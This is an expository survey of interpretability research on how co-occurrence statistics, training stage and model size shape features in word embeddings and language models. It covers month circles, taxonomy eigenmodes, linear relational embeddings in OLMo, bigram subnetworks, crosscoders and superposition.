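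The Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles concern the war years that these years are no longer like the others, which weakens the symmetry. The pattern in Gemma is distorted differently, because the model processes a year digit by digit. Prompts that end in 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations because the years share digits, regardless of their history.

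Places vary in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. They computed the modes numerically because the states don't lie on a regular grid. The leading modes change slowly across the country and later ones change faster, and together they lay the states out as a curved map. Word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma all show similar modes. This test is looser than the one for months because the researchers chose by eye the two parameters that set how co-occurrence declines with distance, though they report that the choice hardly matters. They also set aside Gemma's leading mode, which mainly separates states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

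Language models also arrange the names of hues in a colour wheel, which Karkada and colleagues describe as a form of perceptual grounding. Their own theory supports the weaker claim that a model could learn this arrangement from word statistics without perceiving colour. The wheel would follow if "red" co-occurred with "orange" more than with "green", and people who can see colours would produce that pattern when they write.

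### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Writers often mention neighbouring months together, so the circle might only reflect how often each pair of months co-occurs. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia matrix for 25,000 words and set the joint probability of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which made the corresponding cells of M* zero. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited matrix.

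The circle reappeared with the months in the right order, and the inner products between the months' vectors were close to the deleted associations.

The circle depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the theory predicts that the inner product of two months' embeddings would equal their cell in the matrix, which is now zero, so the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings can keep only the strongest modes, which depend on many words at once. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Each seasonal word whose counts with the months remain in the matrix gives some information about where the months fall in the year.

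Karkada and colleagues put this into a model in which every seasonal word i has a time of year t_i when it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here g is a bump that peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words are otherwise independent at any given time t, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry that the theory first assumed for the months now follows from a simpler assumption and extends to the whole seasonal vocabulary. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block always has 144 cells, so in a large vocabulary the deletion hardly changes the leading modes. For the same reason, the gender structure remains after the co-occurrence of "king" with "queen" is deleted. The seasonal modes also stay separate from modes for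 attributes like gender when the model includes both.

In a smaller experiment, Karkada and colleagues tested whether seasonal words account for the order of the months. They kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-by-month cells set to zero, and recovered the order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", they could not recover it. With larger sets of helper words, the error fell as the set grew, and it fell faster for seasonal words than for words picked at random.

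However, the researchers had chosen the seasonal words by comparing them with the months' embeddings, using the known order of the calendar. The small experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen words carry enough information to order the months. The deletion in the full matrix is better evidence that ordinary vocabulary carries this information, because nobody selected those words for the purpose. As with the analogies, deleting sentences would be a harder test than editing the matrix, because it would also remove some of the counts between months and seasonal words.

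### The trouble with "May"

"May" is both a month and a common verb, and the two share one static vector. The words that occur near the verb move this vector away from the circle. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when computing the months' principal components, both in the main comparison and in the deletion experiment on the full vocabulary.

Gemma misplaces "May" in the same way when it has no context. For the bare token "May", its activations stay off the circle through all the layers. For "The month of the year is May", the activations start with the same distortion, but it fades from layer to layer until "May" sits among the other months. Pair counts explain the misplacement but not its correction, which Karkada and colleagues list among the things that a future theory would have to explain.

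### How a taxonomy splits

Categories such as birds and fish lie on no line or circle, but they do have distances. WordNet, a large database of English, links words by the "is-a" relation, with "owl" placed under "bird", "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence on Wikipedia falls steeply with this distance, and fitted the average entry of M* with

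f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

Each extra link between two words reduces their association to 29 per cent of its previous value. The association is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one link, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four.

Take seven words: "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Putting f(d) into the matrix and diagonalising it gives these leading modes:

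| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The contrast between plants and animals involves six words, while the contrast between flowers and trees involves two. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" are all associated with one another, and each of these associations adds to the eigenvalue of the broader contrast. Nava and Wyart's theorem generalizes this to symmetrical trees. The matrix for a split near the bottom of the tree is a corner of the matrix for a split higher up. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of its corner, so broad splits come first.

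Real taxonomies are lopsided and real counts are noisy, so Nava and Wyart looked for the pattern statistically. They removed words with several meanings, which left 11,735, and took symmetrical fifteen-word trees from WordNet, each with three levels of two-way splits below its root. Only 21 words could be the root of such a tree, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each root. They then compared the first k eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix with the first k from the embeddings. Their measure of overlap equals 1 when the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions.

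The researchers used two baselines to check whether the agreement could arise by chance. In one, they shuffled vectors among words across the whole vocabulary. In the stricter one, they shuffled vectors only among the fifteen positions of a given tree, which keeps the same set of vectors and pairwise similarities and breaks only the match between words and positions. Word2vec-style embeddings scored well above both baselines. With two levels of splits instead of three, the number of possible roots rose to 144, and most of them still scored above the stricter baseline.

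The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model in the same family, also beat both baselines. Each unembedding vector belongs to one token, and the model compares it with the final activation to compute the probability that the token comes next. Like a word2vec vector, it doesn't change with context, so a theory of static embeddings is more likely to hold here than elsewhere in a language model. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the agreement was much weaker, though still better than chance. Nava and Wyart gave those models single words without surrounding sentences and did not search for the best layer, so the test may partly explain the weak result.

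### Function or counts?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation of hierarchical geometry. They start by defining the vector for a category in terms of its effect on the next token. Adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

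This requirement means that all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal vector, since otherwise adding the vector would favour some of them over others. Adding the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" shifts probability from other animals to mammals. The animal vector must not cause any such shift, so in Park and colleagues' account the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it.

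Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The held-out words scored close to the predicted value on that vector, and random words scored close to zero. Adding the plant-to-animal direction changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by −0.06. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so individual pairs of words did shift. The change follows directly from inner products with the unembedding vectors, whatever the context, so this intervention doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the category.

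The angle between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was near 90 degrees across the noun categories, but much less structure than these categories have would also produce a right angle. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the analysis on categories made of random words and got the same geometry. Opposites such as joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Even an untrained, random unembedding matrix gave the same pictures.

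Their explanation is a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring any angles. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, this leaves most vectors nearly perpendicular to one another. Six tokens with six perpendicular vectors of length 1 show what follows. Call the first three "bleggs" and the first of those a "lant", and let the average of the members' vectors stand for each category. The blegg vector has an inner product of 1/3 with the lant vector and 1/3 with itself, so it is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, although both categories are made up. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, for which the product is −2. Their argument needs the average.)

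Park and colleagues knew about part of this problem. They found that shuffled unembeddings also give right angles whenever the child's words are all among the parent's words, and they explained why with a calculation much like the one above. As a control, they drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but persisted for the real ones. The objection therefore undermines the simple plots but not this control. The right angles persist for the real vectors because the members of a real category resemble one another, so two different samples of them give nearly the same vector.

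Word counts would produce this resemblance within categories. Nava and Wyart applied the same procedure, including its separate samples, to artificial embeddings built from f(d) alone. The differences between child and parent were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, and replacing the true parent with a random category disrupted the effect. This geometry served no function in the artificial embeddings, because nothing in that model predicts or steers anything.

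The functional argument may still be sound. Park and colleagues say they aim to describe linear representations if these exist, not to explain why they do. Their theorem gives the geometry that perfectly clean category vectors would need, and co-occurrence counts explain why a network would come close to it without being trained to produce clean categories. The eigenvectors support Nava and Wyart's case better than the angles do. Made-up categories can largely pass the angle test, so passing it is weak support for any theory. Shuffled trees fail the eigenvector test, and the Gemma result holds with or without whitening.

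### What agreement says about cause

Co-occurrence statistics are known to cause the shapes in word2vec embeddings, because training uses only the co-occurrence counts, and when researchers change the counts, the embeddings change as the mathematics predicts. For Gemma, the evidence is only that the trained model's representations resemble the predicted ones. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Nava and Wyart trained a language model on altered text to test whether the statistics cause that resemblance.

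The resemblance is limited evidence that pair counts produce the circle, because the symmetry argument applies to any table of similarities. If the inner products between a model's month vectors depend only on the interval between the months, the vectors will have the predicted sine and cosine coordinates wherever the similarities came from. They could come from pair counts, longer stretches of text, or the usefulness of a circle for calendar arithmetic. A circle in Gemma confirms that the model treats the months evenly, but it supports the counts as the source only if the model also shows quirks that the counts explain and the alternatives don't.

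The misplaced "May" is such a quirk. Word statistics can explain it, because "may" is usually a verb, while calendar arithmetic gives a model no reason to put "May" anywhere but between April and June. This suggests that word statistics shape Gemma's representation of the months, at least before context changes it. The misplacement isn't evidence for pair counts in particular, since statistics over longer contexts would also separate "May" from the other months.

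Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry of word embeddings may be useful for function but is not driven by it. That is true of word2vec, where a taxonomy serves only to fit the co-occurrence counts. But in a language model, gradient descent strengthens whatever improves prediction, so a circle of months that first arose from the counts could become sharper because later layers compute with it. To separate the two influences, one could train a model on text that swaps "March" and "September" everywhere except in questions of calendar arithmetic, then check which order the months follow in the circle.

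## When do such features appear in language models, and does size matter?

Word counts predict the shape of some features in fully trained language models. If they also cause those features, a model should acquire a feature once it has trained on enough relevant text, and it should learn common facts sooner than rare ones. To test this, researchers need to know what text a model had been trained on at each stage. They can find this out for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers have released the training text, the means to reconstruct its order during training, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

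### Counting facts in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used these materials to compare how often facts appear in the text with how the model represents them. They took 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. In the fact that Paris is the capital of France, "France" is the subject and "Paris" the object. The researchers counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object across about two trillion tokens. They dropped the relation between a landmark and its continent because 74 per cent of the answers were Antarctica.

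To examine the representations, they used a linear relational embedding. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the activation s for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer passes through many nonlinear layers before the model produces the final activation o, from which it predicts "trumpet". A linear relational embedding replaces all those layers with one matrix and one constant vector:

o ≈ Ws + b

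Each entry of the matrix W is the rate at which one coordinate of o changes with one coordinate of s. Merullo and colleagues averaged these rates over eight examples of a relation. If the resulting W and b also map "Cat Stevens" to "guitar", and work for most other musicians, then the activations for musicians encode the instrument in a form that a single linear map can decode.

The causality score tests this map by measuring how often edits based on it change the model's answer as intended. For example, the experimenter runs W backwards to find the change in the "Miles Davis" activation that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", makes that change inside the model, and checks whether the model now predicts "guitar". Faithfulness, a simpler score, measures how often the linear map gives the same answer as the model. Merullo and colleagues relied on it less because an early checkpoint that gives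 the same answer to almost every question can score well without having learned the relation.

The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues called a relation nearly linear when its score exceeded 0.9. Relations typically reached that level once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B (seven billion parameters) and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B (one billion). GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, required about 2,000 co-occurrences.

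The stage of training mattered much less than the co-occurrence count. Relations whose pairs had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, two per cent of the way through training, were very likely to have a high score already. We would expect this if a feature needs a certain amount of exposure, no matter when in training it comes.

### Is there really a threshold?

The thresholds of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 don't show that anything abrupt happens at those counts, because a score that rises gradually with the count would also cross 0.9 at some point. A cutoff of 0.8 would give lower thresholds. Some relations are also nearly linear even though their counts fall below the threshold.

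A model can also learn facts without forming a single linear map for them. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average in the whole training text. Given five examples, OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, although the causality score is 44 per cent. Sometimes the linear map forms before the model can answer most questions correctly. At one point in training, the causality score for the relation between foods and their countries was 65 per cent, while the model answered only 42 per cent of the questions correctly.

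Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about the effect of size from three models. OLMo-1B needed four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, which suggests that larger models need less exposure. But GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo-7B, though the two are nearly the same size. GPT-J learned from a different collection of text, and the researchers had to count its co-occurrences over whole documents instead of training sequences. On OLMo's text, that method overcounts by only about 6 per cent, far too little to explain the twofold difference.

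Frequency may not be what causes these features to form. Facts about countries are common, but they also appear in encyclopaedia entries and other formulaic writing, which may make them easier to learn in a uniform way. The direct test would be to retrain the same model on text in which some of the facts appear less often. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims because such training costs too much. Barez and colleagues note that researchers seldom run controlled experiments on training data at realistic scales.

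Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate how often a name appeared in the training text from how well the linear map worked for it. For objects, about 70 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true count, far better than estimates based on the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. For subject–object pairs, the estimates were hardly better than always guessing the average, partly because most pair counts lie close to it. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The strong link with co-occurrence therefore holds for averages over whole relations and is much less informative about any single fact.

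Co-occurrence is a weaker predictor outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit's outside colour, the correlation was only 0.42. One of these relations pairs tasks with occupations, and a model can learn what a historian does from many sentences that never contain the phrase "researching history".

### Pairs before longer patterns

The earliest OLMo checkpoint in that study came after 41 billion tokens of training. Researchers usually use Pythia to study how training begins, because this family of models has 154 public checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000.

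Early in training, a language model can improve quickly by learning how common each token is (unigram statistics) and then which token tends to follow which (bigram statistics). Bigram statistics are narrower than co-occurrence within a window because they count only adjacent tokens, in order, but both involve only two tokens at a time.

Experiments suggest that several kinds of neural network learn simple statistics before complicated ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on artificial data that matched the training data in simple statistics, such as averages and pairwise correlations, but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks did well on these data early in training but lost this ability later, when they had come to rely on patterns that the artificial data lacked. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics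 of transformers* (2024) reports a similar progression in transformers trained on natural language, which first use interactions among a few tokens and later among more.

One explanation uses the Taylor expansion of the loss, a sum of terms of increasing order. As long as the first k terms describe the loss well, the network responds only to statistics that involve up to k quantities at a time, and earlier terms generally start to matter before later ones. Deep linear networks similarly learn broad distinctions before fine ones, but the order of learning there depends on how much of the data a mode explains, whereas here it depends on how many tokens a pattern involves.

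*Position* (2026), an argument for studying how networks change during training, raises the simpler possibility that networks just favour very common patterns, and that simple patterns may happen to be the common ones. In text, a preference for simple patterns is hard to separate from a preference for common ones. "New York" can't be rarer than "New York City", because every occurrence of the longer phrase contains the shorter one. A fairer test would compare how early a model learns a common long phrase like "once upon a time" and a rare pair of words.

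### A bigram model inside the language model

A fully trained language model no longer predicts text like a bigram table. One measure of the difference is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next. Pythia 1B's surprisal has a correlation of only 0.632 with a bigram table's.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a bigram table that might remain inside trained language models. They froze each model's weights and learned a mask that kept some weights and set the rest to zero, so that the remaining network imitated bigram probabilities with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings was enough to raise the correlation between the network's predictions and bigram probabilities to 0.959.

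Removing the bigram weights from the full model ruins it, so that it only repeats one frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network has almost no effect. Most of the bigram weights are in the feedforward part (MLP) of the first layer. That layer turns the representation of the current token sharply towards the representation of the next one, and the small subnetwork reproduces much of this turn by itself.

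The subnetwork's match with the bigram table stops improving at about 10 million weights regardless of model size, so the subnetwork needs a smaller share of the weights in larger models. The extra capacity of a larger model therefore seems to be used for other things. However, Chang and Bergen excluded the embedding tables from both the mask and the weight count. Those tables grow with the model and may hold much of its information about bigrams.

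The method also has a weakness, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that partly reproduced bigram predictions even in networks with random weights, especially when they inserted embeddings from a trained model. The correlations were lower in those networks, though. Removing the subnetwork's weights also damages the trained model, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them.

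The model continues to use pair statistics after it has learned more. Its own predictions resemble bigrams most closely early in training, but the subnetwork is most compact over two thousand steps later, at around step 4,000. Half a million weights then achieve a correlation of 0.949 with the bigram table, compared with 0.919 for the same number at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may reuse some of these weights for subtler predictions, which would make the bigram information harder to isolate.

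### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows individual features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from many checkpoints at once. It produces one list of features and gives each feature a separate direction vector at every checkpoint. A vector near zero means the checkpoint doesn't have the feature, and a longer vector means the feature is stronger. As a check, they trained probes for the same features and found that longer vectors went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.867).

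Ge and colleagues examined a middle layer of each of two models at 32 checkpoints. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than one per cent of the way through training, and then tended to persist. Before that point, both models were rapidly learning the unigram and bigram statistics of the text, and their loss approached the lowest value those statistics allow. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

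This division does not necessarily contradict the idea that co-occurrence produces features, because a crosscoder is designed to find sparse features, each active on only a few inputs, while the features that M* predicts are mostly dense. In Wikipedia embeddings, for instance, nearly every word has a score on the contrast between biography and geography. If a language model learned such directions in its first thousand steps, a crosscoder could easily miss them, and Ge and colleagues describe the representations of that period as dense. Their result shows when sparse features form but does not establish whether dense ones formed earlier.

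The order in which sparse features form fits the idea that models learn simple patterns first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that detect repeated sequences or depend on wider context mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend is weak across features in general. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which each feature peaked. Differences in rated complexity therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

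Features can keep changing after performance stops improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features in Pythia that detect particular tokens, such as the "ans" in "vans", and are later replaced by features that detect whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. Because this happens even after the model's accuracy on the test has levelled off, someone who tracked only accuracy would date the broader features too early or miss them.

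Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-160M and reports that a feature's eventual interpretability is predictable 5 per cent of the way through the autoencoder's training. Yang scored each of the autoencoder's directions by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. Directions in the top tenth at step 1,000 ended with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. This is useful to know about sparse autoencoders, but it can't show when the language model's own features formed, because that model had finished learning before the experiment began.

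### What pair counts leave out

Some patterns leave no trace in pair counts at all. Suppose that film reviews come in only four forms, all equally common:

| First word | Second word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| really | good | recommend |
| really | bad | avoid |
| not | good | avoid |
| not | bad | recommend |

"Good" appears in half of the reviews, "recommend" in half, and both together in a quarter, exactly as expected by chance, so their PMI and their entry in M* are both zero. Both values are also zero for every pairing of a word with a verdict. A model that used only pair counts could therefore predict the verdict no better than chance, even though the two words together always determine it.

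Real reviewers use "not" less often. If it appeared in one review in five, "good" would appear with "recommend" 80 per cent of the time, and pair counts would give a decent first guess. The model would have to combine the words to predict the rest correctly. This may be why the order of learning is so regular. Pair statistics often approximate a longer pattern, and a network can reduce its loss considerably with the approximation before it has to learn the exact pattern.

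Grammar provides a real example. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb agrees with "teachers", though "is" would be the better guess from the preceding word, "desk", alone. Ge and colleagues traced how Pythia-160M handles such sentences. Features for plural nouns appear first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appear later. A few tens of features account for most of the model's performance on these sentences. Removing them disrupts it, and keeping only them largely restores it.

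Induction goes further beyond pair counts because it can work on pairs of tokens that never occurred in the training text. If a story introduces someone called Zelda Quorn and later mentions "Zelda" again, a model with induction features can predict "Quorn" because that followed "Zelda" the first time. The model has learned a rule for using the text it is given, and the rule applies to any pair of tokens.

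Whether a model learns to use its context in this way depends on a different kind of statistic. Barez and colleagues cite experiments with artificial sequences in which transformers learned from examples in the prompt only if items in the training data came in bursts and there were many rare classes. Pair counts can show a burst, because the word co-occurs with itself more often than chance, but they don't show that the model should look back at the earlier occurrence and copy what came next.

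Language models learn from pair statistics early in training and keep using what they learn. But pair counts can't explain all of a model's features, and they are least useful for explaining those that combine several words or depend on the current text.

### Do features appear at a particular size?

Each dimension added to a word embedding makes room for one more eigenmode, so each feature requires its own minimum number of dimensions, and there is no single size at which features in general appear. This has not been proved for transformers, which can also store more features than they have dimensions. Extra width may help a network in another way, by giving it more chances of favorable starting weights.

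Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much more abrupt change. They compared language models of different sizes and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the features they tracked were active in models with under 200 million parameters. Between 160 million and 410 million parameters, the share of active features rose by 92.9 percentage points. If this is right, almost all of the features require about the same minimum model size, which would be surprising for features that range from common to rare.

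The jump may come from the method. Sawmya and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of a model with 12 billion parameters, then rotated the smaller models' activations to match that model's as closely as possible. Their appendix shows that this alignment also improves sharply at 410 million parameters. In a badly aligned model, features would look inactive even if the model had them in some other arrangement. The autoencoder also had only 512 directions and allowed only one to be active for any input, so poorly aligned activations could all be assigned to the same few directions.

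Ge and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 98,304 features to a model with 160 million parameters, a size at which Sawmya and colleagues found almost nothing. Many of those features form during training, and some affect the model's grammar. The two studies looked for different things, since Sawmya and colleagues asked whether small models have the features of a large one. Even so, the comparison is another reason to doubt that models of this size have hardly any features.

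The size of the dictionary also affects which features researchers find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a sparse autoencoder recovers the most common features in its training data first and adds rarer ones as it gets larger. Their predictions held for autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions, trained on two large text-embedding models. For example, larger autoencoders contained many of the same features as small ones. If the same holds for language models, a dictionary with 512 directions shows only the most common features, and researchers may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a rare one. This can make a gradual change look like a threshold.

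Other evidence suggests a gradual trend with model size, though the results may also depend on the autoencoder used. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of features responding to just one token falls from 1.48 per cent in GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to 0.47 per cent in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.14 per cent in the nine-billion-parameter version. The two Gemma models make the fairer comparison, because they share a tokenizer and belong to the same family. But two autoencoders from a different project, applied to a Llama model with eight billion parameters, had almost no single-token features. The model, tokenizer, training data and autoencoder all differ in that comparison, so we can't tell which of them matters.

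Even within one model, how much of an activation is sufficient depends on what it is needed for. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) broke activations into components at eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven language models. They needed 73.0 per cent of the components to reconstruct the activations, but only 6.6 per cent to preserve the model's predictions, with a loss of 0.80 percentage points of accuracy. Activations rebuilt from this smaller set missed about 96 per cent of the original variance. Both percentages depend on a penalty for keeping components that the researchers fixed in advance, so the contrast is more informative than either number.

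How large a network must be for a feature therefore depends on whether the feature only has to be present or also has to affect the output. The thresholds in OLMo concern effects on the output, because the causality score counts successful edits. The jump between 160 million and 410 million parameters concerns only whether a direction becomes active, which can happen without changing the model's predictions.

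## Is a feature held in one place in the network?

It is easier to test whether a feature affects a network's output if the feature is held in a single neuron, because one neuron is easy to read and switch off. Several early findings suggested that features could often be found in single neurons.

### Neurons for faces, French and patents

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They trained it to reconstruct each image, with a penalty that favoured sparse activity. They then tested how well each neuron separated 13,026 photographs of faces from about 24,000 other images.

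The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8 per cent, so the neuron made about half as many errors. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74 per cent. Other neurons scored 76.7 per cent for human bodies and 74.8 per cent for cats' faces, against the same 64.8 per cent baseline. When the researchers removed the training images in which a face detector had found a face, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5 per cent, so its selectivity came largely from having seen faces.

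These scores don't show that the network kept its information about faces in that neuron. Le and colleagues searched the whole network for the neuron that best tracked faces, and others may have tracked them nearly as well. The researchers also never switched the neuron off to see what the network lost.

Later papers described neurons that responded to more abstract properties. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to generate reviews. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported neurons in an image model that responded to one person or topic in photographs, drawings and written words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) cites both as examples of neurons that seem to respond to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues looked for more of these neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion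 parameters.

The study used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe picks out the single neuron that best predicts a property. One neuron in the middle layers was enough to predict some properties of a whole passage. For example, some neurons were active almost only in French text, and others almost only in patent documents or in code written in Go.

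Gurnee and colleagues switched off neurons that detect French. In the smallest model, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the same procedure raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, and other neurons probably carry much of the same information. So a neuron can be enough to detect French without being the only place where the model represents it.

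### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons respond to more than one subject. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to compound words such as "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The neuron for "prime factors" also responds to "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those top examples would have thought the neuron responded to German.

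Neurons that each respond to several things can together identify a single phrase. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", but each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly. Those other things differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the property and, for some properties, on the size of the model. Single neurons predicted programming languages and facts about people better in larger models than in smaller ones. For parts of speech and compound words, size made little difference. Some simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron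 for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

Splitting makes the probes hard to interpret. If three neurons predict "athlete" much better than one, the feature may be spread over neurons that each respond to several things. Or the model may have separate neurons for footballers, hockey players and swimmers, and no feature for athletes in general. A high score for one neuron can also be misleading. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity in ordinary text. The rest came from section headings, which were rare among the examples used to test it.

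### A random fifth of a layer

Sparse probes use the most informative neurons, but Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) chose neurons at random in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained linear probes to sort new sets of images into classes, using the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output of ResNet50, an image classifier. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, a probe using a random 20 per cent of the neurons came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. Different random choices gave nearly the same result.

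This can happen if, for example, every neuron's activation equals the feature's value plus independent noise of size 1. Averaging all 2,048 neurons then reduces the noise to about 0.02, and averaging 410 of them reduces it to about 0.05. Both are small, so losing four-fifths of the layer hardly matters. Nanda and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They found that a large enough random set of k neurons did about as well as the layer's k leading principal components, which means the sample captured most of the variation that any k dimensions could.

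The number of neurons needed depends on the task. To keep 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy, ResNet50 needed a random tenth of the layer's neurons for CIFAR10 and for 37 breeds of pet, but half for the 100-class version of CIFAR and four-fifths for 102 kinds of flower. Finer distinctions may need more of the layer. Nanda and colleagues tested only image models. When they retrained networks with a narrower last layer, the redundancy shrank considerably.

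These results are compatible with the single-neuron findings, because a layer can contain one neuron that tracks a property very well while hundreds of others also carry information about it. The random samples rule out the idea that a few neurons in this layer hold all the information about the classes, since a random fifth of the layer would usually miss most of those few. They don't show whether the information lies along one direction, because a direction can involve every neuron in the layer.

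### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A network may have to represent more features than it has dimensions, and if each feature is rarely active, it can store them all along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They tested this idea by building a small network whose features they knew because they had generated them.

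The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimizes

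L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

added up over all inputs and features, where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves many predictions.

Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly two parts:

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first part falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second part, a sum over pairs of different features, grows when their directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the recovery of the other. In a linear network, the second part always outweighs the gain from an extra feature, so the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, a feature's negative overlaps cause no error as long as no other feature is active, because the ReLU sets them to zero.

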